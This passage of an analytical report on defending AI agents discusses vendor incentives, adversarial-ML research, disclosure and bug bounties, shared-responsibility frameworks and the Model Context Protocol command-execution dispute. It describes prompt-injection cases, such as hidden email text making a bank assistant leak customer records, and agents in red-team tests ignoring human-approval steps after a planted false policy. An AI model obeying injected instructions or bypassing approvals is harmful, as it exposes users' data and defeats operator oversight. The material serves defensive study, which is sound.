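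Reputation also gives vendors a reason to invest in defence. Anthropic publishes its models' results on prompt injection next to those of its competitors, which suggests it thinks buyers care. Outside benchmarks make it harder for vendors to hide weak products. So far, though, the weaker vendors have not caught up with the better ones, and the gap between models in PromptArmor's benchmark remains very wide. Reputation also mainly discourages failures that people can trace to the vendor, and a customer who loses money after a leak may never learn which company's assistant was responsible.

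Vendors have more reason to spend on defence when they use their own products. Anthropic's staff work with its models, so an attack on those models could expose the company's own code and correspondence. Operators also bear some of the loss from attacks on their agents, but this has not been enough to make most of them careful. In the survey that Choi cites, only 22% of organisations applied their access controls to agents consistently. Choi also cites a 2025 IBM finding that 97% of organisations reporting an AI-related security incident lacked proper access controls for AI. This does not show that the missing controls caused the incidents, because the figure leaves out organisations that had no incidents.

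A person who sets up Meta's agent Muse at home has no bargaining power, but Meta runs the agent for millions of people, and an attack that worked on all of them would threaten the whole business. Meta therefore has a strong reason to prevent attacks large enough to make the news. It has less reason to prevent small thefts if the victims blame themselves or the shop. It would have even less if victims had to prove that the agent was at fault, as British bank customers once had to prove that the cash machine was at fault when they were defrauded.

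## What researchers study and how they report flaws

Researchers choose which attacks to study, develop defences and look for flaws in products that people already use. They supply much of what is known about how agents fail, and without that knowledge someone who loses money after an attack on an agent can hardly prove that the agent was at fault. Their work achieves little if no criminal could carry out the attacks they study, if their defences cost too much to use, or if their reports of flaws never reach anyone who can fix them.

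### Attacks in papers and attacks in practice

According to the literature review in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, most research on attacks has concerned evasion, usually through small changes to the inputs of a single model, while practitioners worry more about poisoning and model theft. The review also notes that real models are parts of larger systems, whose weaknesses after deployment get little study. The difference between what researchers study and what practitioners worry about has probably narrowed. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) classified AI papers from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024, and about a quarter concerned extracting models or reconstructing their training data.

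Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners how much access outsiders had to their systems, and compared the answers with the access attackers have in research papers. All six types of attack they examined were possible against some of the systems, but attackers in the papers often had more access than outsiders had in practice.

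In most of the poisoning papers, for example, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Fewer than 11% of the practitioners took that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. About 30% used no public data at all, and another 20% used less than 10%. For attacks that rely on repeated queries, the comparison was as follows:

| Queries an outsider can send | Practitioners | Evasion papers needing this many | Model-theft papers needing this many |
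|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

The other 19% did not answer. The table makes the mismatch look larger than it is, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where the attacker can send a million. Such an attack threatens about 24% of the systems. Only two of the 11 evasion papers describe an attack that would work on systems that allow fewer than 100 queries.

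Research on backdoors is closer to practice. To plant a backdoor through training data and then trigger it, an attacker needs to both access the data and submit inputs, and only 4.7% of the practitioners let outsiders do both. But 48% fine-tuned models from other organisations, which could already contain a backdoor, and 12 of 32 backdoor papers studied that situation.

Grosse and colleagues did not send the questionnaire to people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the results provide little evidence about operators of hosted language models. A bank's email assistant would be in the bottom row of the table, since strangers can write to it as often as they like. It also replies to them, so an attacker can see how each attempt went. An attack that looked unrealistic against a factory's private model in 2023 may be practical against such an assistant.

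### The case for idealised problems

In the best-known research problem, the attacker may change each pixel of a picture by at most 8/255 of its full range, and wins if the classifier names the wrong object. This limit lets researchers compare defences under the same conditions, although criminals don't have to respect it. A model that fails this test will also fail against an attacker with more freedom, so passing is necessary for security but far from sufficient. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also gives reasons for such research that are unrelated to criminals, namely that it tests how an algorithm behaves in the worst case and measures a kind of progress that accuracy does not capture.

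Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the field lost much of this clarity when it turned to language models. They titled the 2026 version of their paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They point out that researchers have not solved even the pixel problem after a decade of work, and that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

An attacker can write anything to a language model, so there is no natural limit like the one on pixels, and there is no formal definition of a "harmful" answer. The worst attack is also difficult to find, because a computer can calculate how to adjust each pixel slightly but cannot adjust a word in the same way. People still found stronger attacks by hand than programs did. Without a strong automatic attacker, researchers cannot tell whether a defence works or has not yet been tested against the right attack.

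Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Some of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that filters answers much as the judge does can score almost perfectly and still fail wherever the judge is wrong. Vendors also update hosted models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment.

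The success of a prompt injection is easier to judge, because the assistant either sent the records to the attacker or did not. But a realistic test takes a lot of work to build, because it needs a working mailbox, tools and tasks.

Rando and colleagues accept that newer models resist the average attack better, but see little improvement against the worst attacks. The results for Claude Fable 5.1 fit this pattern, since it resisted nearly all the known attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark but not the stronger automated attacker in the coding tests. Still, that attacker is a sign of progress, because the field had lacked strong automated attacks.

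Some researchers recommend that each paper make clear whether its aim is to expose a real danger or to advance understanding, and that papers meant to advance understanding study small, formal problems. Some of these problems are also practical, such as whether hidden text can change which customer's record a program opens.

### Defences that others can afford

Defences developed in research can be impractical. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the winning entry in a competition to protect image classifiers. The defence reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures from 79% to 62% and required training on more than a billion images, yet attacks still succeeded more than half the time. By the break-even formula from Raff and colleagues, even if the defence had stopped every attack, attacks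 would have to make up more than a fifth of all inputs to justify that loss of accuracy.

Lohn and Hoffman wanted more research on protections outside the model, such as a second sensor of a different type, or ways of collecting data that make tampering harder. The survey by Grosse and colleagues suggests that many companies could use defences that depend on a core of trustworthy data. Only 18% of the practitioners surveyed either took more than half of their training data from public sources or did not know how much they took.

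Governments and companies both pay for research. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded work on defences through its GARD programme and on testing military AI through SABER. The UK AI Security Institute helped create Gray Swan's benchmark. Companies employ researchers directly, and two of the four people who wrote the paper on lack of progress work at Anthropic.

Prizes are another source of money. In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its public contest, offering $300,000 to people who find ways to break leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A contest buys many attempts cheaply because it pays only for success. But this one pays only for attacks, so somebody else must pay for the defence. The whole prize fund might not cover one specialist's pay for a year, based on an estimate from the defence contractor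 whom Mink and colleagues interviewed.

### From discovery to fix

Suppose a researcher finds that hidden text can make assistants like the bank's send out customers' records. In coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it before making it public. With ordinary software, the vendor reproduces the fault, corrects a few lines of code and sends every customer the same patch. The researcher then publishes the details, traditionally about 90 days after reporting the flaw.

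Some disclosure deadlines are getting shorter because AI now finds software flaws so quickly. In November 2026 Anthropic cut its own from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others (Anthropic, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). This works if the vendor can produce a patch in that time, but nearly every step is harder for a flaw in a model.

The researcher must first show that the attack works, but the same message may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. OpenAI's bounty programme for safety flaws, launched in March, accepts a prompt injection only if it succeeds at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). This rule saves staff from investigating attacks that worked by chance. But it also excludes an attack that works one time in ten, even though a criminal who sent ten such emails would have about a 65% chance of at least one success, if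 each attempt were independent.

The researcher must then work out whom to tell. The flaw might be in the model, the connector or the bank's own software, and the researcher may not know which model the bank uses. Of the 264 AI vendors that Piao and colleagues examined up to August 2025, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that train their own models, 48% did. Piao and colleagues suggest that a company building on someone else's model should forward reports to the developer, or at least name the model so that researchers can contact the developer themselves.

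Even experienced researchers do not always know where to report flaws. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. One form had seven fields and another had 53, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Most did not ask for everything a developer needs, such as the model's version and whether the reporter used it through a website or another company's product. Some researchers post their attacks on social media instead of reporting them.

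An attack on one model often works on others, yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. A researcher therefore has to contact each affected company separately. The earlier paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argued for better ways for outsiders to report flaws in AI systems. FLARE-AI is a form meant to provide one. It has up to 30 questions, six of them required, and can send the report to dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. The reporter chooses the recipients, and can also download the report without sending it.

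Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts while designing the form, but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. The form also creates a risk of leaks, because if 20 organisations receive the details of an unfixed flaw, carelessness at any one of them could expose it.

### When there is no clean patch

A developer who receives the report may not be able to fix the flaw like an ordinary software bug. Lohn and Hoffman mention a bug that OpenAI noticed in GPT-3, one of its early language models. The company decided that the bug was not serious enough to justify retraining the model, which would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. Retraining against one kind of attack can also make a model more vulnerable to another. Vendors and researchers may also disagree about who should fix a flaw, as they did in 2026 over the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting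 models to tools.

But many flaws in agents are partly flaws in ordinary software. Piao and colleagues note that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has patched a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to run any program on a user's machine. The patch did not require a model that could never be fooled. Similarly, the maker of the bank's connector could add narrower permissions in an update.

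Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates flaws partly by whether anyone can fix them. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, gives developers advance notice of "security vulnerabilities", a category limited to flaws with a specific and feasible technical fix. It puts most problems with a model's behaviour in another category. This makes sense for flattery, because keeping that flaw secret doesn't protect users. Prompt injection is harder to place, because it can cause immediate harm but can't be completely fixed in the model.

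Because vendors often cannot repair the model, Lohn and Hoffman proposed also disclosing flaws to users and their security teams. A bank that knows about a flaw can disconnect its assistant from account records while the vendor works on the problem, rather than unknowingly taking a risk it might have refused. The UK government had a policy of not disclosing individual flaws in "vulnerable-by-design" software, reasoning that fixing one brings no security benefit. Lohn and Hoffman feared that the same reasoning would leave many users of AI systems uninformed.

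A warning to thousands of users will also reach attackers. Lohn and Hoffman thought this danger modest, because demonstrated attacks on machine learning often failed outside the laboratory. They recommended including working examples so that users with customised models could test their own copies. Including them was reasonable in 2022 for an attack such as a pattern painted on a missile launcher, which has to work from every camera angle. It is much less safe for prompt injection, where the working example may be a paragraph that anyone can paste into an email.

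However, a researcher could give the vendor the full attack and leave that paragraph out of the warning to operators, telling them only which product is affected, what an attacker could make it do and which permission to switch off. Banks have staff who can act on such a notice, but someone who uses Muse at home could do little more than disconnect a mailbox or a payment card.

### What bounties pay for

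A bug bounty is a programme in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws. About 40% of the vendors in the study by Piao and colleagues ran one. The policies that mentioned AI flaws treated them very differently:

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples (evasion) | 4 | 1 |
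| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |

Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce content that its developer has forbidden. Google excludes jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to fix fully. The second reason also applies to prompt injection, but the first doesn't, because prompt injection usually harms someone other than the person who wrote the instructions. Vendors generally accept a flaw more readily if the report describes a familiar kind of damage, such as access to another customer's data. Researchers who find a prompt injection should therefore show what data an attacker could steal with it.

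Of 33 programmes that published their rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine usually paid more and four paid less. OpenAI has since raised its rewards, and an exceptional critical finding can now earn up to $172,000, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

OpenAI has also widened the range of flaws it pays people to report. It used to argue that model security problems did not suit a bounty because they "cannot be fixed directly". Its March 2026 safety programme accepts prompt injections that reliably hijack someone else's agent and make it leak data or act harmfully. Ordinary jailbreaks remain excluded, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular dangers, such as biological weapons. The company may have changed its mind because attackers can now profit from what agents do.

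AI has made reports much easier to write. Apple has limited how many open reports a researcher can have after unchecked AI findings flooded its reviewers (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme for a similar reason (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). These measures protect reviewers' time, but a newcomer with a genuine discovery may have to wait longer. Reports of flaws in models could be delayed most, since reviewers may need to repeat an attack many times to check it.

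### Protection for researchers

A researcher who tests a hosted model usually has to break its terms of service, which forbid the behaviour an attacker would try. The company can close the researcher's account or sue. In the United States, it might rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or on a copyright law against bypassing technical protections.

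*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who research its systems in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close these researchers' accounts. If it closed one by mistake, it would offer an appeal and restore the account. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep dangerous details private for an agreed period, avoid harming users and stop testing if they came across personal data.

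Criminals might pretend to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal promise protects only people who follow the rules, and that a court could examine their conduct afterwards. A company deciding whether to close an account has less time to investigate, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse.

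"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Its evidence that fear deters researchers comes from informal discussions with colleagues who did the research anyway, so it cannot show how many others gave up. The paper also objects that Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide alone whether someone had acted in good faith, so their promises of protection offer little reassurance to a researcher whose findings embarrass the company.

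Such promises became easier to make in January, when HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for other companies, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over good-faith testing, including attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. HackerOne says a company should not decide alone what counts as good faith, and should not withdraw the protection afterwards. New programmes get the safe harbour for conventional security research by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Adopting it does not change which flaws a programme accepts, so a company can promise not to sue over jailbreaks and still refuse reports about them.

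Developers also set their own terms for researchers. Anthropic's policy is to have researchers do only what is "minimally required" to prove a flaw exists and coordinate with the company before publishing, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The first rule is hard to apply to flaws that appear only some of the time, because measuring how often an attack works means repeating it.

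A company can give up only its own right to sue. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that this does not necessarily cover all AI research. Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption, with the Justice Department's support. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* describes the gaps in protection that remained. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of the ten state bills it examined.

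Testing a whole agent may require permission from several companies. OpenAI's safety bounty requires researchers who test connections to outside tools to obey the terms of the tools' operators. To test the bank's email assistant from the incoming message to the leaked record, a researcher would need the consent of the model developer, the connector vendor and the bank, and any one of them could refuse.

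## How vendors and operators divide the work

The model developer, the connector vendor and the bank also have to divide the work of defending the email assistant, and they seldom negotiate it task by task. If the customer keeps the vendor's default settings, those settings determine much of the division. The documentation describes what else the customer needs to do, and the contract defines each side's obligations. Some vendors also publish a shared-responsibility model, a document that lists which security tasks fall to the vendor and which to the customer.

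These ways of dividing responsibility come from cloud computing. Early customers often assumed that Amazon Web Services would protect whatever they stored on its servers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026). Amazon taught them that it secured the cloud itself, while they had to secure what they put into it. Responsibility is harder to divide this way for an AI agent, because an email that a bank passes to a hosted model can change what the model does next, whereas a document in cloud storage does not change how the storage works.

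### Defaults and advice

Microsoft says that whoever performs a task is generally responsible for securing it, but that a vendor may offer a control as a setting for the customer to configure. If the setting is off by default, it does not protect a customer until they find it and turn it on.

Google's guide *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Beanish, 2025) divides each security measure into "What we do" and "What you should consider". For example, Google cleans the data it uses to train its Gemini models. A customer that fine-tunes a model has to clean its own data, and can use tools that mask personal details or flag unusual changes in a dataset. The customer's half is advice, so a busy team can easily put it off.

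Logging also depends on a setting. Google's Vertex AI platform does not log prompts or answers by default, except to monitor for abuse, and neither does Model Armor, Google's filter for prompt injection and other threats. This default protects privacy, since a full log of customers' letters would be worth stealing. But after a leak, a bank that never turned on logging might be unable to work out what the model did with the attacker's message.

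Model Armor is also a paid product that adds some delay to each request, according to Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)*. The bank must therefore decide whether to buy the filter before it knows how often anyone will attack the assistant. If every agent came with a filter, small customers wouldn't have to make that decision, but they would all get slower responses and probably pay more.

Microsoft advises customers to start with ready-made products such as Copilot, because these leave them the least to secure. It recommends building on a hosted platform only if no ready-made product meets their needs, and training their own models only if they have deep expertise. Microsoft sells Copilot, so the advice suits its business, but it is also sensible for a firm without security engineers. However, such a firm gets only the controls that Microsoft chooses to offer.

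### One agent under three models

Suppose the bank builds its assistant on Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service, which runs the agent on Microsoft's computers and connects it to tools such as web search and document stores. The bank writes the agent's instructions, chooses its tools and decides what it may do.

Microsoft's shared-responsibility model has three layers: the AI platform, the application built on it, and how people use the application. On a hosted platform, Microsoft makes the customer responsible for securing the application and its use. Google Cloud has a shorter list of duties for its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) is the most detailed of the three. It was published by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group to which Google has contributed parts of its own security framework. It has five layers, adding one for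 information and one for the model supplier. CoSAI noted that Amazon Web Services had not published a shared-responsibility model for AI by May 2026.

The table applies all three to the bank's assistant. The Microsoft column also draws on Microsoft's list of recommended practices for customers.

| Task | Microsoft | Google Cloud | CoSAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the servers and the platform | Microsoft | Google | Platform vendor |
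| Make the model resist malicious instructions | Microsoft, with built-in filters | Not mentioned | Model developer |
| Screen the material that the agent reads | Bank | Not mentioned, but part of securing its application | Bank, but shared for retrieved documents |
| Decide which records the agent may open | Bank | Bank | Bank |
| Require human approval for risky actions | Bank | Not mentioned | Bank |
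| Test the system with attacks | Bank | Bank, as part of general security testing | Bank for the application, vendors for the model and platform |
| Watch for attacks | Bank | Google for the platform, bank for its application | Mainly the bank |
| Pay for losses | Not assigned | Not assigned | Left to law and contracts |

All three give the bank control over access to its records, which fits what each party knows. They differ most on prompt injection. Google Cloud's list does not mention it, so a customer has to infer that defending against it is part of "securing your own applications", a phrase a bank's lawyer might take to mean passwords and software updates.

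CoSAI assigns responsibility in a case much like the bank's, in which a prompt injection makes a customer-service chatbot reveal personal data. The model developer is responsible for how vulnerable the model is to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform vendor is responsible for keeping customers' systems separate so that the damage cannot spread. The application developer is responsible for checking inputs and limiting access to data. The organisation that deploys the chatbot is responsible for deciding which data it may reach and for having a plan for when something goes wrong. The bank holds both of the last two roles because it built its own assistant. If it had bought a finished one, the seller would have held the application developer's role.

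CoSAI's table of prompts divides the text that reaches a model into seven types, including the user's message, the developer's instructions and the documents that the system retrieves. How many of these a customer is responsible for depends on which kind of service it buys. A customer that runs everything on rented servers is responsible for six of the seven. On a hosted platform it is responsible for two and shares responsibility for a third, and with a finished product it is responsible only for what its users enter.

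Retrieved documents, one of the main routes for indirect prompt injection, are the one type of data for which the vendor and operator share responsibility on a hosted platform. This is an exception to CoSAI's central principle that every component should have exactly one accountable party. It also means that responsibility for the same email can depend on how it reaches the model. If the bank's program passes a new email straight to the model, the email is probably raw input, and the bank is responsible for it. If the assistant finds that email a week later while searching old correspondence, it is a retrieved document, and responsibility is shared.

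Highly independent agents are another exception to the principle. CoSAI grades agents from level 0, which only supply information, to level 5, which act on their own across several fields. At levels 0 and 1, the organisation using the agent is accountable for its actions. At levels 2 and 3, where people approve plans or supervise the work, the application's developer is accountable. At levels 4 and 5, the developer shares accountability with the vendor of the agent platform, while the organisation still sets the limits. This could reward a careless customer, because if the bank stops reviewing replies before they go out, the assistant moves up a level and the vendor takes on part of the blame, although it had no say in the decision.

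Another difficulty is that CoSAI uses a management scheme that distinguishes the responsible party, which does the work, from the accountable party, which answers for it. For content filtering, CoSAI makes the model developer accountable and the organisation using the system responsible. A developer is unlikely to agree to answer for a filter that thousands of customers configure as they like.

None of the eight roles CoSAI defines is specifically for a company that makes only connectors, even though the maker of the bank's connector could have prevented the leak by offering narrower permissions. CoSAI makes the application's developer accountable for plugins and connections to data. The bank can meet that duty by rejecting a badly designed connector, but it may not be able to get the connector changed.

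### What contracts leave open

CoSAI states that dividing tasks does not settle who bears the loss when someone fails to perform one. It leaves penalties, liability and repairs to the law, contracts and each organisation's own rules. It advises organisations to agree on consequences with each vendor and to demand specific contract clauses for the most independent agents.

Vendors' advertised promises mostly concern their own conduct. Curry and Beanish explain that Google promises to process customers' data only as the agreement and the customer's instructions allow, not to train its models on the data without permission, and to store prompts no longer than reasonably necessary to produce an answer. Microsoft says its agent service similarly keeps customers' prompts separate from one another and does not use the data to train foundation models. An attacker could copy the bank's customer records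 without the vendor breaking any promise about training or storage.

A bank might argue that a model that follows an attacker's instructions has processed data against the bank's instructions. The vendor could answer that it processed exactly what the bank's application sent. A contract that named prompt injection would avoid this argument.

Documentation also affects the dispute. If the vendor has published the model's weaknesses and told customers to restrict its permissions, the bank can plan around them. The same warning helps the vendor if the bank complains later, because the product behaved as described. Disclosing weaknesses may therefore strengthen a vendor's legal position. This gives vendors a useful incentive to disclose them, but it also means they can warn customers about a weakness instead of fixing it.

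Several contracts may apply to one leak. Microsoft notes that separate data-handling terms apply when an agent uses outside tools, such as Bing Search or another company's service. In the bank's case, the model vendor's terms would cover one part of the data's path and the connector vendor's terms another, so each vendor could say that the failure happened in the other's part.

The analysts Dave Vellante and Krista Case argue in SiliconANGLE that agents need an agreement on four points: what each party may do, who can stop the agent, who can show what it did, and who pays for a failure. The bank can settle the first by setting permissions. It can stop the assistant by disconnecting the mailbox, though it may want the vendor's help at night or on weekends. Showing what the assistant did depends on logs, some of which exist only if the bank turned them on. Who pays will remain unsettled unless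 the parties have agreed on it.

A large bank can negotiate over these points. CoSAI suggests asking model vendors for the results of adversarial tests, platform vendors for deadlines for reporting incidents, and vendors of agent software for documentation on how to override an agent. The bank could reasonably ask for notice before a vendor weakens a safeguard or routes requests to a different model, since either change could invalidate the bank's own testing. A small firm usually has to accept the standard terms, although the law limits how much liability a vendor can avoid through them.

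### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

In 2026 a default setting in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) led to a public argument about who should protect AI tools. Anthropic had released MCP in November 2024 as a common way to connect models to files, databases and other tools. Its software can start a connector on the developer's machine by running a command taken from a configuration value. The security company OX Security found that the software did not check whether the command was safe, so anyone able to change the value could run their own commands on that machine.

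TechTalks' *Anthropic’s MCP vulnerability* reported in April that the software involved had been downloaded more than 150 million times and that more than 200,000 public servers were potentially exposed. The server count is an upper estimate, since some of those servers may block outsiders from changing the value. But the researchers did run commands on six live services with paying customers.

Anthropic, Microsoft and LangChain, which supplies software for building agents, replied that this was expected behaviour. In their view, MCP has to be flexible, and its designers should not dictate what developers may run. LangChain said application developers must check the inputs their applications accept. Makers of coding tools added that users have to decide which projects they trust.

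There are good reasons for this position. The feature exists to start programs, and the designers of a general-purpose protocol cannot know which programs a particular developer needs. Anyone who installs an ordinary software package also runs a stranger's code and has to judge whether to trust it. The application's developer decides whether outsiders can reach the setting. If a company puts its configuration page on the internet without a password, it is hard to blame the protocol alone.

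OX argued that the vendors were leaving a difficult security task to tens of thousands of developers, many of whom have little training in it. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads its research team, proposed that MCP block arbitrary commands by default. Developers who needed them could add an option whose name made the danger clear. This would keep the flexibility Anthropic wanted, and auditors could find the risky cases by searching a program for the option.

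The proposal has drawbacks. Existing programs that rely on the feature would probably stop working until someone changed them, and programs that were never updated would get no protection. Some developers would switch the option on just to make an error message go away. Those who really needed it would still have to check their inputs.

Even so, OX has the better argument about the default. If 20,000 developers each had to write their own check and 99% did it correctly, 200 products would still be unsafe. A safe default would protect every developer who does not need the feature, including those who have never heard of the problem. This matters more now that AI assistants write so much of the code that connects programs. OX observed that these assistants rarely examine whether the software they build on is safe, and that inexperienced developers are unlikely to do so either.

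The comparison with installing a package is also weaker for coding tools that read web pages. The researchers found that a malicious page could lead one such tool to change the setting and run the command without the developer approving anything, so the developer would not have chosen to trust a stranger's program.

Marketplaces that distribute MCP connectors could also have acted. OX submitted a harmless test listing to 11 of them, and nine published it without a security review. GitHub rejected it, so marketplaces can catch such listings. The protocol's permissive default, a marketplace's failure to review and a developer's failure to check could all be causes of the same break-in under the NESS test. The case for changing the default first is that one organisation could do it for everyone else.

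### Where experts place responsibility

The preference for action by companies at the start of the supply chain has support among AI risk specialists. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. After each round, the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could change their answers. This procedure, known as the Delphi method, aims to separate real disagreement from misunderstanding. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

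The experts rated how responsible each of seven groups was for dealing with 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose models had a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 or 5 for most of them. People affected by AI decisions mostly scored 2 or 3. Users had moderate responsibility at most in the results, but the paper's discussion describes users, deployers and infrastructure providers as having moderate to high responsibility for many risks.

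Attacks on AI systems were only one of the 24 risks, and experts rated only the risks they knew about. Of the 272 experts, 103 listed such attacks among their areas of expertise. The ratings across all risks are therefore indirect evidence about defence against attack. However, the experts agreed on the role of general-purpose AI developers particularly often for risks involving system safety and malicious use.

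Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that they asked for a single rating covering ability, duty and causal influence, not a separate rating for each. This is a serious limitation for prompt injection, because developers can reduce the risk but cannot yet remove it. An expert might give developers a 5 because they ought to do more, while believing that operators can prevent more of the damage today.

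The definitions also leave the operator's position unclear. A "deployer" puts an AI system into a product or service, inside or outside its own organisation, while a "user" relies on a system without changing it much. A bank whose staff use a ready-made assistant could be either. Anyone citing the study to show that operators have little responsibility would need to explain why the bank counts as a user rather than a deployer.

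Most of the experts were neither vendors nor operators. Of the 227 who gave their type of employer, 102 worked at universities and nine at leading AI companies. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence over the analysis. Banks are operators and would gain from a finding that developers should do more, though nothing suggests that the funding changed the result.

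One expert with experience on the deployer's side strongly disagreed, arguing that the deployer is primarily responsible for preventing leaks of private information because it "controls the levers" that reduce exposure. The deployer chooses the vendors, negotiates their terms, sets access rights and decides how long to keep records. The model developer often does not know what the data are for or what the deployer has promised its customers. In this expert's view, the developer still owes the deployer safe defaults and working safeguards, but these duties are secondary.

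The comment was about privacy, but the reasoning applies closely to the bank's assistant, where the harm is a leak of private records. Another expert, writing about bias, gave a reason to put more responsibility on the companies that run AI platforms. Many developers simply switch on the platform's bias-detection tool and trust that it works. A bank might do the same with a prompt-injection filter, and its protection would then depend on how good the vendor's filter was.

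Saeri and colleagues also warn that when many parties share responsibility, it can happen that none of them takes it. They recommend that developers and governing bodies keep the main responsibility and that everyone else add layers of protection. This arrangement is reasonable for the risks they studied as a whole, but it gives operators too small a role in defending against attacks on agents, because the operator's limits on an agent's access may be the most reliable layer.

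### Knowledge, scale and control of damage

The best argument for giving work to vendors is that they know the model and can change it. A vendor can study the training data and examine how the model handles hostile text, while an operator such as a bank sees only the model's answers. This supports requiring vendors to test the model, publish the results and fix what they can. It is a weaker reason to hold them responsible for every successful prompt injection, because no known training method prevents them all.

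Vendors also have the advantage of scale. Microsoft can observe attacks across the AI systems that customers run on its cloud. Four techniques made up roughly 90% of the attack activity it saw: malicious links (52%), jailbreaks (16%), misuse of tools and agents (12%), and abuse of identities and passwords (10%). A single bank might see too few attacks to notice such a pattern, and it could not build a filter as cheaply as a vendor that spreads the cost over thousands of customers.

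Serving many customers can make a vendor less attentive to unusual cases. An attack aimed at one bank's procedures would barely change Microsoft's figures. A default that suits most customers may also be too loose for a bank or too strict for a hotel, so someone who knows the business has to adjust it.

How much adjustment a control needs depends on the action it governs. In an example from Google Cloud, a user asks an agent to set up a virtual machine, but a prompt injection makes it try to delete all the databases. A rule outside the model blocks the deletion. A vendor could switch on that rule for every customer, since almost no customers want an agent to delete all their databases. The bank's case needs more local knowledge, because only the bank can tell which customers have authority over other people's accounts. A request for several people's accounts might be an attack, or it might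 come from a customer who manages the finances of elderly parents.

The operator can also usually limit damage fastest, because it can cut the assistant off from the mailbox within minutes, while a vendor may need weeks to retrain a model. But the operator's controls depend on the vendor's software. In tests by Microsoft's own attack team, agents ignored requests for human approval, or bypassed them because of a false policy the testers planted in the agent's memory. A bank that requires approval for every large payment can still lose money if the platform does not enforce that rule.

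The vendor and the operator therefore need different duties over the same control. The vendor should make sure that an approval step or access limit works even when an attacker has fooled the model, and should turn on by default the version that is safe for most customers. The operator should narrow that control to fit its business and test the result. If the operator asks for a limit that the vendor does not offer, the vendor has effectively made the decision for it.

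This division assumes that the operator can do its part. A bank can hire people to write access rules and read logs, but a plumbing firm that connects an agent to its invoices probably cannot. By the standard that Porter and colleagues proposed, a duty is not sensible if its holder can't carry it out, even if the vendor's documentation assigns it clearly. The vendor's default is likely to be the only access policy such a customer's agent ever has, so the vendor should choose it with that in mind.

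## Standards, regulation and public programmes that assign duties

Vendors choose default settings for commercial reasons unless a law, a standard or a large customer leads them to choose differently. Since January 2025, governments and standards bodies have published several documents that assign defence against attacks on AI to named roles. Most are voluntary, and the most relevant part of the main binding law will not apply until December 2027.

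### The UK code and the European standard

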